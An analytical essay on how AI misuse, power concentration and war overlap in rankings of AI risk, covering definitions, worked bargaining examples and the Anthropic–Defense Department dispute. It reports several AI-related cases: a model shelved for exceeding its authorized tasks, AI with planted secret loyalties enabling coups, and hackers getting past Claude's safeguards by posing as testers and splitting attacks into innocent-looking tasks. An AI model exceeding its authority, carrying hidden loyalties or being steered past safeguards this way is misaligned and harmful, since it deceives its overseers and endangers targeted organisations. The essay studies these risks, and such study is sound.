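# How misuse, power concentration and war overlap in rankings of AI risk

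## The three categories and what a ranking of them is for

Rankings of AI risk order the ways advanced AI could cause large-scale harm by priority. Governments, charities and people choosing a career can use them to decide what to work on first. Some of these dangers come from AI systems that turn against the people who built them. Others come from people, and would remain even if every AI system did exactly what its owners wanted. Writers usually name three dangers that come from people: misuse, such as a terrorist attack planned with AI; the concentration of power in very few hands; and war. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, lists each separately among the world's most pressing problems.

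The three categories are hard to separate. A government that uses AI to crush its opponents is both misusing AI and concentrating power, and a neighbour that fears such a government may go to war over it. If the same disaster belongs to two or three categories, it is unclear what a ranking of the categories means.

### Obedient AI

Obedient AI here means AI that reliably does what its controllers intend. Assuming that AI is obedient lets us look at the human dangers by themselves. *Overview of transformative AI misuse risks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the reason for doing this: even if researchers solve alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to pursue), human decisions about how to use the technology could still end in catastrophe. Current systems do not yet satisfy the assumption. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved its model GPT-6.1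 Astra because it tended in tests to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) illustrates which worries the assumption removes and which it leaves. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asks the reader to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. A national security adviser would worry first about what these people want. If they simply follow instructions, like mercenaries, two worries remain. Terrorists might hire a few of them, or a dictator or a rogue company might own them all. He thinks the danger from larger and more established actors deserves more worry, probably a good deal more.

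A system's "controller" here is whoever it actually obeys, who may not be its owner or apparent commander. *Extreme power concentration*, from 80,000 Hours, describes AI systems with secret loyalties, which appear to serve their users while advancing the aims of one person or a small group. Such a system is perfectly obedient in the sense meant here, but to that person or group rather than to the general who thinks he commands it. Likewise, a hacker who takes over an army's drones becomes their controller, even if the army still legally owns them.

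The assumption also makes the human dangers larger, because obedient AI removes two restraints on people. 80,000 Hours points out that people who distrust their own AI may hesitate to attempt a coup with it, since it might turn on them. Amodei observes that today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and that people often refuse to go beyond a certain point.

### Misuse, power concentration and war

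Misuse is the deliberate use of AI by people to cause serious harm. For example, a small group could have an AI system guide it through making a contagious virus, and then release it. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, but Amodei thinks groups like it could not make contagious agents. In the past, the people able to build such a weapon had long training, good careers and much to lose, so they seldom wanted to. He fears that AI will give this ability to people who want to build such a weapon but lack the skill.

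Authors differ on who can commit misuse and whether it must be intentional. 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* covers "a country, group, or individual", and Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, also include nation states and corporations. The forum post counts reckless deployment as well as intentional harm. This report does not count recklessness as misuse.

Power concentration is an outcome in which a small group holds largely unchecked power over everyone else. 80,000 Hours sets a very high threshold, describing a few people who make all of the important decisions about the future. It illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI, which wins three of the nine seats on a council that runs all AI development in the United States. Apex also supplies the council's computer systems. Over six years, its AI drafts most of the proposals, and its security rules determine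 what the other members can see. By 2035, executives from Apex and a second firm steer every major decision, so they don't need to seize the council outright, although they could.

War is large-scale organised violence between states, or between the sides in a civil war. Two nuclear-armed states fighting over an island are at war whether they use swarms of automated drones or rifles. AI may provide the weapons or the reason for fighting. 80,000 Hours estimates a one-in-three chance of a war between great powers before 2050, and thinks such a war would be more likely to end in human extinction if the states had new weapons of mass destruction.

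Misuse is an act, power concentration is an outcome, and war is a relation between armed parties. We identify misuse by what somebody did, power concentration by who rules at the end, and war by who is fighting whom. One event can therefore fall into all three categories. A list of road dangers that reads "drunk driving, paralysis, collisions" has the same overlap. Every entry is a real danger that deserves attention, but all three occur when a drunk driver hits another car and paralyses its passenger.

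80,000 Hours had a milder version of this difficulty in its own list. It used to rank "meta" problems, such as improving how institutions make decisions, alongside problems such as pandemics. It removed the meta problems in *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), partly because mixing the two kinds made comparison hard. Misuse, power concentration and war all look like ordinary problems, so it is easier to miss that they are also a mixture.

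### A power grab is not yet power concentration

In a power grab, someone seizes control of an institution or a state. The clearest AI version is an automated military coup, and 80,000 Hours describes several ways one could happen. A military might train its AI systems to obey the head of state instead of the law, a developer might plant secret loyalties in them, or an attacker might hack many of them at once. Past coups needed people willing to take part, but a group with enough obedient machines could perhaps stage one without human accomplices.

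A successful power grab today would not amount to power concentration in 80,000 Hours' sense, because no single institution makes all the important decisions. Even the most powerful government doesn't, since no country earns more than a quarter of the world's GDP. Whoever took over a government would still have to deal with other states and foreign companies. 80,000 Hours warns in its profile that there may be a long path from controlling one institution to controlling the future. A power grab could be an early step on that path, or the last step if power were already in few hands.

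Power can also concentrate without anyone seizing it. A company or country with a monopoly on advanced AI might keep growing faster than the rest of the world until it held more than 99% of all resources, quite possibly without anyone breaking a law. 80,000 Hours calls such routes quite speculative.

The label therefore determines which cases a ranking covers. In June 2025, 80,000 Hours announced a profile on "AI-enabled power grabs", and its website now lists "extreme power concentration" among its core problems. A coup in a mid-sized country fits the first label but probably not the second, while the company that outgrows the world fits the second but probably not the first.

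### What people use rankings for

Nobody can work on everything, and 80,000 Hours argues that people who refuse to compare problems still choose between them, only with less thought. It ranks problems by where one more person would do the most good, to guide careers, and believes that work on the most pressing problems can be 100 to 1,000 times as valuable as work on many familiar causes. Donors face the same choice with money. Grey and Segerie similarly sort risks by severity to help set priorities for limited resources.

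Regulation needs an order of priority too. Amodei would begin with transparency rules and write narrower laws once there is strong enough evidence of a particular danger, and he thinks biological weapons may be close to that point. He later called for the authorities to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). That would require deciding which capabilities get a threshold first.

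A ranking can compare dangers by at least four quantities, and each may put them in a different order. In an invented example, a terrorist attack using AI has a 10% chance of happening and would kill 1 million people, while a war has a 3% chance and would kill 100 million. Spending another $100 million on prevention would lower the chance of the attack from 10% to 5%, but the chance of the war only from 3% to 2.97%.

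| Quantity | Attack | War | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10% | 3% | Attack |
| Severity (deaths if it happens) | 1 million | 100 million | War |
| Expected harm (probability times deaths) | 100,000 | 3 million | War |
| Value of extra work (expected deaths prevented) | 50,000 | 30,000 | Attack |

80,000 Hours cares most about the value of extra work. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* describes a search for problems that are big, neglected and solvable. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, a post on an earlier version of the method, defines solvability as the share of a problem that people could expect to solve by doubling the resources devoted to it. That share might be 10% or more where progress is easy and 1% where it is slow.

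A problem can place much higher in such a ranking because few people work on it. 80,000 Hours looks for the widest gaps between how the world spreads its effort now and how it ideally would, and gives AI-enabled power grabs, which only a handful of people work on, as an example. It ranks the seizure of power above great power conflict, but a reader can't infer from this that it thinks the seizure is more likely, because it may just think that fewer people are working to prevent it.

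Severity is also hard to compare, because the three categories cause different kinds of harm. Unlike war, power concentration might kill no one. 80,000 Hours concedes that the powerful could choose to let everyone else live in better material conditions than today's very richest people. The harm would be that almost all of humanity had lost any say over its future, perhaps permanently. To rank that loss against a war, someone must decide how many deaths would be equally bad.

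The threshold for a catastrophe also matters. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. An attack that killed a million people and harmed few others would meet neither definition. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would count as existential even if it involved no fighting. 80,000 Hours shows how much the choice of threshold can matter by comparing two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of people and one that kills everybody. The second is about 1% worse if only people alive today count, but far worse if future generations count too, because humanity could not recover.

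Some rankings don't specify what they measure. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how concerned they were about various scenarios. 80,000 Hours notes that an answer of "extreme concern" might mean that the researcher found the scenario likely, disastrous, or both.

### Three ways the categories run together

Two categories overlap by definition when a single event meets the definitions of both.

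In a causal link, one event brings about another. A rough test is whether the second event would be less likely without the first. One danger can also make another less likely. 80,000 Hours reasons that if one country held all the power, the risk of great power war would disappear, and that if only one actor had dangerous capabilities, catastrophic misuse of biological weapons would be much less likely. But before then, the prospect of total victory could raise the stakes of competition and make the competitors more reckless. 80,000 Hours thinks it is unclear whether power concentration would, on balance, reduce or increase other AI risks.

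A shared cause is a condition that makes several categories of risk more likely at once. For example, according to 80,000 Hours, the rapid invention of new weapons could set off arms races that end in war and could also give terrorists new means of attack. Slowing the spread of these weapons would reduce both dangers, while preventing a terrorist attack would leave the danger of war unchanged.

This invented story contains all three categories. Norland and Estia are racing to build the strongest AI, and Norland's companies release their models before they have tested the safeguards. A small cult uses one of the models to make a virus, and two million people die. Norland's president declares an emergency, cancels the election and puts the army and every large data centre under her own office. Estia's leaders, already afraid of falling behind, now face a rival that has no parliament to restrain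 it and whose AI programme may soon be too strong to resist. They send swarms of AI-guided drones against the data centres, and Norland fires back.

The race is the shared cause. It made Norland's companies careless, which helped the cult, and it made Estia fearful, so there would have been some danger of war even without the cult. The attack then gave the president her grounds for emergency rule, which gave Estia its reason to strike.

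The drone strike is an overlap by definition, because people deliberately used AI to cause serious harm and the same strike started a war. Grey and Segerie's definition of misuse includes nation states, so under it the strike is both misuse and war. An author who reserves "misuse" for terrorists and criminals would call it only war. The president's decree is a power grab, but it leads to power concentration in the full sense only if she defeats Estia and nobody is left who can check her.

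An analyst with separate files on misuse, power concentration and war could put this history in all three. When do overlaps like this make a ranking wrong?

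## Is misuse by a government a power grab?

When a cult releases a virus, hardly anyone would call it a power grab. But a government that uses AI to jail its opponents seems to do both at once, so perhaps misuse and power concentration are the same thing whenever a state is involved. The argument would go like this:

1. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause serious harm.
2. A government that deliberately uses AI to cause a catastrophe thereby gains or secures control over its own people or over rival states.
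3. Gaining or securing that control is power concentration.
4. So catastrophic misuse by a government is power concentration under another name.

If this is right, a list that ranks the two dangers separately should take governments out of its misuse entry. But the conclusion goes further than the premises support. Even if every catastrophic misuse by a government concentrated power, power might also concentrate in other ways, so the two wouldn't be the same danger. The premises also have problems, starting with whether a government can misuse AI at all.

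### Where published classifications put governments

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets out plans by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, for preventing severe harm. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work about as well as people.) The paper groups risks by the kind of precaution that would work against them, and a summary site, *Risk Areas*, lists the four groups. In misuse, a user tells the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the AI knowingly does something the developer did not intend. Mistakes are harms the AI does not foresee. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour would not have prevented the harm.

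Suppose a dictatorship builds its own model and orders it to pick out dissidents for arrest. This isn't misuse, because the user is also the developer, so nobody has acted against the developer's intent. It isn't misalignment, because the AI does what its developer wants. Nobody made a mistake. The harm isn't structural either, because it would have stopped if the dictator had changed his mind. An AI that follows its developer's orders can therefore cause serious harm that fits none of the four groups.

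DeepMind's misuse category doesn't cover everything people might do with AI, because it leaves out governments and companies that build their own. The omission makes sense given DeepMind's measures against misuse, which include restricting access to dangerous capabilities and monitoring how people use them. A developer can apply these measures to its customers, but not usefully to itself. The category does cover a government that takes somebody else's AI. Amodei worries a little that undemocratic states could expropriate the large data centres that foreign companies have built on their territory. Their use of the stolen models would be misuse in DeepMind's sense, even if they did exactly what a dictatorship did with its own model.

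Amodei himself puts much more emphasis on governments. He separates misuse "for destruction", which he expects mainly from individuals and small groups, from misuse "for seizing power", which he expects from large, established actors. The second kind includes conquest, because a country whose army controlled much better AI than any other could gain power over other countries as well as its own people. He worries about, in order, the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies.

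Amodei explains the division in a footnote. An actor has to become stronger than everyone who might resist in order to seize power, so we should watch those who are already strong or who have the best AI. Destruction only requires a weapon that is much easier to use than to defend against, so even weak actors can do enormous damage, and there are many more of them. This is a good reason to expect most destruction to come from small actors, but it doesn't show that governments misuse AI only to seize power. Amodei himself discusses AI-led cyberattacks for state-sponsored espionage under destruction.

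The broadest definition of "misuse" comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin applies the term to any existential catastrophe that comes mainly from human decisions about AI, so war and totalitarianism are both kinds of misuse. Martin then sorts the catastrophes by how they end. He calls the outcome war if AI-driven war kills everyone, and totalitarianism if people live on under a permanent and obviously horrible social order. A third category, "decay", covers AI-driven weapons killing everyone outside a war, as well as societies becoming too fragile to survive.

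Because these labels depend on how a scenario ends, misuse by a government can receive different ones. One of Martin's invented scenarios, in which hackers backed by a rogue state attack an enemy's financial system and the damage spreads around the world, counts as decay. So does the story of AdvanTech, a company that uses its AI monopoly to manipulate the media and escape regulation, though many other writers would call that power concentration.

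This disagreement goes back to at least 2023, when two classifications grouped these risks differently. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside) puts concentration of power under malicious use, next to bioterrorism, and covers military competition separately, under AI races. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell) separates weaponisation by criminals from weaponisation by states, and its state category includes law enforcement as well as war.

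The last two columns of this table apply each set of definitions to a hypothetical case in which a government uses AI that it built.

| Work | What "misuse" covers | Government crushes dissent at home | Government conquers a neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | A user causes harm against the developer's intent | No category | No category |
| Amodei | Destruction, mostly by small actors, and seizing power, mostly by large ones | Misuse for seizing power | Misuse for seizing power |
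| Martin | Existential catastrophes that come mainly from human decisions | Totalitarianism, if the regime is permanent and rules most of humanity | War if it ends in extinction, totalitarianism if it ends in permanent rule over most of humanity |
| Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside | Malicious use, including the concentration of power | Malicious use | AI race |
| Critch and Russell | No single category; weaponisation by criminals or by states | State weaponisation | State weaponisation |

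### Whose rules does misuse break?

Calling something misuse means that somebody used AI in a way they shouldn't have. The plain definition, deliberate use to cause serious harm, leaves out who decides which uses are wrong. Taken literally, it would cover a country that sends armed drones against an invader, since their operators deliberately kill people. Amodei thinks drones have been key to defending Ukraine and considers this a legitimate use. A definition that excludes such cases needs a baseline for acceptable use, which could be the developer's rules, the law, or morality.

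The developer's rules are the easiest baseline to apply, because a company can write down what it forbids and look for customers who do it. But a state that builds its own AI also writes its own rules, so by this baseline it can never misuse what it has built.

The law has a similar weakness, because governments make it. A dictator can legalise the surveillance he wants before he starts it. Even in a democracy, the law may lag behind the technology. Amodei thinks the US Constitution would probably allow the government to record everything people say to each other in public places. Until now this hardly mattered, because nobody could have sorted through so many recordings. AI could transcribe them all and work out the attitudes and loyalties of most citizens. Amodei would support new legislation to stop this, perhaps even a constitutional amendment.

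A moral baseline lets us condemn the dictator's surveillance even though he has made it legal. But people disagree about morality, especially in wartime, when both sides usually believe they are in the right.

| Invented case | Developer's rules | Law | Morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacker uses a company's model to shut down a hospital | Misuse | Misuse | Misuse |
| A dictatorship uses its own model to jail dissidents, as its laws allow | Not misuse | Not misuse | Misuse |
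| A democracy uses a company's model to analyse lawful recordings of public conversations, although the company forbids it | Misuse | Not misuse | Disputed |
| A dissident uses a model that her government has banned to document torture | Not misuse | Misuse | Not misuse |
| A country under attack uses its own model to aim at invading troops | Not misuse | Not misuse | Not misuse, in most people's view |

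The dictatorship does the same thing to the same people in every column, so moving it from "not misuse" to "misuse" changes only the baseline. If misuse means breaking the developer's rules, the argument that state misuse is power concentration doesn't cover states that build their own AI, because they don't misuse it by that standard. The argument is most likely to succeed under the moral baseline, so that is the baseline to test it with.

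### Harm without control

The claim that governments cause catastrophes to gain or secure control is quite plausible. Rulers usually have reasons for the terrible things they do, and staying in power is a common one. Amodei's real-world example is China's use of AI surveillance to repress the Uyghurs, where control is clearly a large part of the aim.

Suppose a dictator has ruled for thirty years, faces no organised opposition, and has an AI-run police force that never disobeys. He hates a small religious minority that poses no threat to him, so he orders his AI systems to find and kill its members, and two million people die. This is misuse by any reasonable moral standard, but it gives him no more power than he had before.

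A defender of the argument could reply that the killings secure the ruler's power by frightening everyone else, which may well be true of many real massacres. But if we count all of a ruler's violence as securing his power, the claim can never be wrong, and we learn nothing about governments from it. The killings might even weaken him by driving skilled people abroad or provoking his neighbours. Obedient AI could also make pointless cruelty easier, since a ruler who depends on soldiers might order them to kill only people who really threaten him.

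Governments can also cause catastrophes by losing control of a weapon. Suppose a state uses AI to design a virus to deter its enemies and keeps it in a military laboratory. A technician accidentally infects herself, and ten million people die, most of them in her own country. The state wanted power over its rivals, but the catastrophe gave it none. Strictly speaking, this is not misuse either, because nobody used the virus on anyone. If thieves had stolen a sample and sold it to a cult that released it, the misuse would have been the cult's. In both cases, the deaths result from a government's decision to build a weapon. An analyst who classified every state weapons programme as power concentration would therefore have to include the laboratory accident.

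### Control without power concentration

A government that gains control at home may still fall far short of power concentration as 80,000 Hours uses the term, because other governments remain.

Amodei describes a world in which several autocracies have equally powerful AI and none can defeat the others, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Each represses its own population, which has no powerful AI to defend itself with. Everyone on Earth might live under a dictatorship that is almost impossible to overthrow, yet no small group would have unchecked power over the whole world, because the dictators would check one another. Amodei thinks that AI-enabled autocracy is worth preventing even if no country ever takes over the rest.

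If we broadened "power concentration" to include any state whose rulers face no domestic check, the term would cover much more state misuse. It would also cover many existing governments, and would no longer refer specifically to the extreme outcome that 80,000 Hours wants to prevent.

Power can also concentrate without misuse, as with the company that outgrows the rest of the world without breaking a law. Amodei gives some arithmetic for how large an AI company could get. He puts the total value of human labour at about $60 trillion a year. If AI supplied that labour at 20% of the cost of people, and one company had a quarter of the market, it would take in

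$60 trillion × 0.20 × 0.25 = $3 trillion a year.

An income of $3 trillion would buy a company a great deal of influence over the governments that are supposed to tax and regulate it, though not unchecked power over everyone else. The company would gain this influence without anyone having told an AI to hurt people. Amodei discusses this under economic disruption, not in his chapters on misuse.

### Which AI-enabled coups are misuse?

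Coups ought to fit the argument better, since their purpose is to gain control. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three ways AI could let a small group stage one: AI's open loyalty to particular leaders, its secret loyalties, and exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at things like strategy, persuasion and hacking.

All three could lead to a power grab, but whether they involve misuse depends on whether misuse is judged by the developer's rules, the law or a moral standard. If a president has the army's AI systems retrained to obey him personally, and the army built those systems, he breaks no outside developer's rules. He probably violates the constitution, unless he changed it first. By a moral standard, he misuses AI once he uses the systems against people who have a right to resist him.

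Secret loyalties are harder to classify. If the head of an AI company hides one in the models it sells to the army, the army has clearly been defrauded. But DeepMind's definition of misuse does not apply, because the head of the company speaks for the developer and no user has acted against the developer's intent. The definition also doesn't quite fit a rogue engineer who inserts the loyalty without the company's knowledge, because the engineer, though acting against the company's wishes, is a builder of the system rather than a user.

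A company's executives could ask an unreleased model that only they can use how to win over legislators, beat competitors in court and get their friends into key government posts. Every step might be legal, and firms already pay consultants for much of this. By a moral baseline, it becomes misuse if the executives intend to escape all control by voters and courts, but outsiders would find that intent hard to prove until late in the process.

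The clearest misuse is a coup by hackers who take over an army's drones. It breaks the developer's rules and the law, and almost anyone would consider it wrong. The hackers, the company head and the executives need not work for any government, so an analyst who merged state misuse with power concentration would still have power grabs listed under misuse.

### GTG-1002

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a hacking campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's own assessment, made with high confidence, is that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. To get past Claude's safeguards, they pretended to work for a legitimate security firm testing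 defences and split the attack into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a few decision points.

The hackers clearly broke the developer's rules, since they lied to get round them. Such hacking is also a crime in most countries, although a state that sponsors hackers probably won't prosecute them. Whether it is morally wrong depends largely on one's view of espionage, which most large states practise against each other.

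GTG-1002 was misuse by a state but not a power grab, let alone power concentration, because nobody seized control of an institution or a state. Stolen secrets may make a government a little stronger than its rivals, but so do better universities, and we don't call those a power grab. The case doesn't refute the argument, which was about catastrophes, because this was not one. But a state could do much worse without gaining control over anyone. If it used AI to wreck another country's hospitals and power stations in revenge for an insult, it could kill a great many people.

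### Anthropic and the US defence department

The other real case is a dispute over who decides what counts as misuse. In January 2026, when the US military was already using Claude, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War) to put the phrase "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic's contract prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. According to a later court opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until February 27 to accept the new term, and Anthropic refused on February 26.

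The government went much further than finding another supplier. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

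Hegseth used the law as his baseline, and Anthropic used the developer's rules. The two baselines conflict only where the law permits something the company forbids, as it might with AI analysis of public conversations. Amodei's reasons are partly moral. He considers domestic mass surveillance a bright red line, but thinks autonomous weapons have legitimate uses and call for great caution.

According to Judge Rita Lin's summary in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, Anthropic holds that Claude is not ready for safe use in fully autonomous lethal weapons or in mass surveillance. This objection loses most of its force if we assume that Claude is perfectly obedient. The assumption doesn't address Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons, which is that a handful of people could operate a drone army without needing anyone else to cooperate.

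It also matters whom the AI obeys. When Claude refuses a general because of Anthropic's rules, it is obeying Anthropic. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse by humans. A model that reliably follows its developer's instructions could follow a general's just as reliably once the developer agrees to drop its restrictions.

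Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws, and it won one case and lost the other. On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic in California, finding that the government had wanted to make a public example of the company for criticising it and had no real basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, one of her reasons was that Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its technology just days before the designation, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage.

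On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how both rulings could stand. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the law in the Washington case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers manipulation by "any person". The majority also concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy.

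So the government did not need to show malice. It showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court found this fear reasonable. The dissenting judge thought this law, too, required malicious intent.

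On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on November 18. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to the request because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the California ruling blocks one designation and the other remains in force.

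The two sides still disagree about what Anthropic forbids. The court's account lists two prohibitions. According to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, said on television on November 20 that the company's terms also rule out battlefield management and weapons development.

Asking for "any lawful use" of AI, as the department did, is neither misuse nor a power grab. A buyer may want the freedom to do something without planning to do it, and armed forces have an obvious reason not to want to need a supplier's permission in the middle of a battle. Thayer (2026) makes this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC*. He argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it keeps control over lawful military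 uses.

Anthropic worries about the government's power. Its petition argues that the appeals court has given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. Both worries are reasonable. Letting developers' rules define misuse means a few private companies decide what an elected government may do with its most powerful technology, while leaving the definition to the law alone gives the government a large say in what counts as its own misuse. Amodei lists both democracies and AI companies among the actors who might use AI to seize power, so he can hardly trust either completely to judge the other.

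A developer's rules are also a weak check on a government that can turn to another developer. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* (2026) suggests that, under the appeals court's reading of the law, the government could use it against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with what an agency wants to do.

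The designation itself involved no use of AI. If Lin is right about the motive, the government punished a company for criticising it and weakened a check on its own power. That would be a very small step towards power concentration, but an analyst who looked only for misuse of AI would miss it.

### How much of the overlap is verbal?

Describing an event without the words "misuse" and "power" can show whether people disagree about the event or only about what to call it. DeepMind's researchers and Amodei would presumably agree on every fact about a dictatorship that uses its own model to jail dissidents. They would classify it differently because they use "misuse" for different purposes. Much of the apparent overlap between published categories likewise comes from differences in wording. Amodei's "misuse for seizing power" covers a large part of what 80,000 Hours calls power concentration,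 so a reader comparing the two rankings may be looking at the same danger under two names.

Other overlaps remain even when everyone agrees on definitions. A president who uses obedient drones to arrest the legislature is deliberately harming people with AI and seizing the state. That act counts as both misuse and a power grab under any baseline except one that lets him write the rules. The same is true when a government uses AI surveillance to destroy its opposition.

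These cases also call for different precautions from the cult with a virus. An AI company can hinder the cult by blocking dangerous answers, and firms that make DNA to order can check what their customers are buying. Neither precaution does much about a government that owns its model and its laboratories. Courts, legislatures, and officers and engineers who can refuse to take part matter more against such a government, and they would also help against a coup by company executives. For someone deciding what to work on, state repression therefore has more in common with other power grabs than with terrorism. This is a good practical reason to group state repression with power grabs, even though the argument that the two are identical fails.

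The argument fails because some state misuse gains no control, and because control over one country usually falls far short of power concentration. How much the first reason matters depends on how often governments would commit AI-enabled massacres or acts of revenge that do nothing for their power, which nobody can reliably estimate. I guess that most large-scale misuse by governments aims at control, so the overlap with power grabs is large and mostly real. The overlap with power concentration in 80,000 Hours' sense is much smaller, because a government would also have to overcome every rival state, and those rivals might go to war to stop it.

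## Fear of a rival's power as a cause of war

In the story of Norland and Estia, Estia's leaders attacked Norland's data centres because they expected its AI to soon be too strong for them. This was a preventive war, which a state starts now because it expects to be weaker later. Such wars are puzzling because both countries lose people and money, and Norland could have promised to share the benefits of its AI and leave Estia alone.

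### Why the promise fails

*Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) showed that under very broad conditions there is some bargain that both sides would prefer to fighting. Suppose two countries dispute an oil field worth $100 billion. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each country $10 billion. Fighting is worth $40 billion to each on average, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $40 billion.

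*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises Fearon's two main reasons why rational states fight. States hide or exaggerate their strength and determination, so each can misjudge what the other would accept. They may also be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain (a commitment problem). The post applies both reasons to superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at nearly all mental work. It concludes that the commitment problem in particular creates a significant risk of war before any state builds superintelligence.

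Before a preventive war, the rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and the declining state would like to accept that promise. But *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both know the promise will be worthless once the rising state is dominant. No court or police force can enforce it, so the declining state may fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

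Powell (2006) argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that researchers had focused too much on secrets and bluffing, which often explain long wars poorly. Two states that know everything about each other's armies and intentions may still fight, because a large, fast shift in power will give one of them a reason to break its word.

### A worked example

Suppose Estia has a 60% chance of winning a war against Norland today, but would have only a 20% chance after Norland's next advance in AI. The winner permanently takes everything the two countries disagree about (the stakes), and each side's losses from fighting equal 10% of the value of the stakes. War today is therefore worth 60% − 10% = 50% of the stakes to Estia.

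After the advance, Norland could expect 80% − 10% = 70% from a war, so it would concede at most 30% to Estia. Norland could promise today to give Estia 50%, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once it was strong.

It could still pay Estia early. Let *w* be the share of the stakes that the countries enjoy before the shift in power. At best, Estia gets everything until the shift and 30% of what comes afterwards. It will keep the peace only if

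w + 0.3(1 − w) ≥ 0.5

which means that *w* must be at least 2/7, or about 29%.

If the stakes are an oil field that yields the same amount every year for ten years, the advance has to be about three years away for Estia to do as well by waiting as by fighting. If it is only two years away, Estia can get at most 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 44% by waiting. It therefore fights for its 50%, even though the war destroys a fifth of what the two countries could have shared.

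Each row after the first changes one number.

| Case | Value of war now to Estia | Most Norland will concede later | Smallest *w* that allows peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50% | 30% | 29% |
| Estia would have no chance of winning after the advance | 50% | 10% | 44% |
| Estia would still win 40% of the time after the advance | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| War costs each side 20% | 40% | 40% | 0% |

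In the last two cases, the countries can reach a deal however soon the advance comes. Estia gains nothing by fighting early if its chance of winning would fall by no more than the combined damage war would do to both sides. If the drop is larger, a later advance makes a deal easier, because Norland can pay Estia more before Norland becomes strong.

Norland doesn't have to be cruel for this to happen. It only has to take what it can get.

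### Sabotage instead of war

AI could make the shift in power both large and fast. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI working around the clock, each doing world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

They describe two levels of military advantage that could follow. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could overpower others in most ways, but its rivals could still deter it with nuclear weapons. It might, for instance, have a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would remove the protection of nuclear deterrence. AI might locate a rival's nuclear submarines or make it possible to shoot down all of its missiles, leaving the rival dependent on the winner's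 goodwill.

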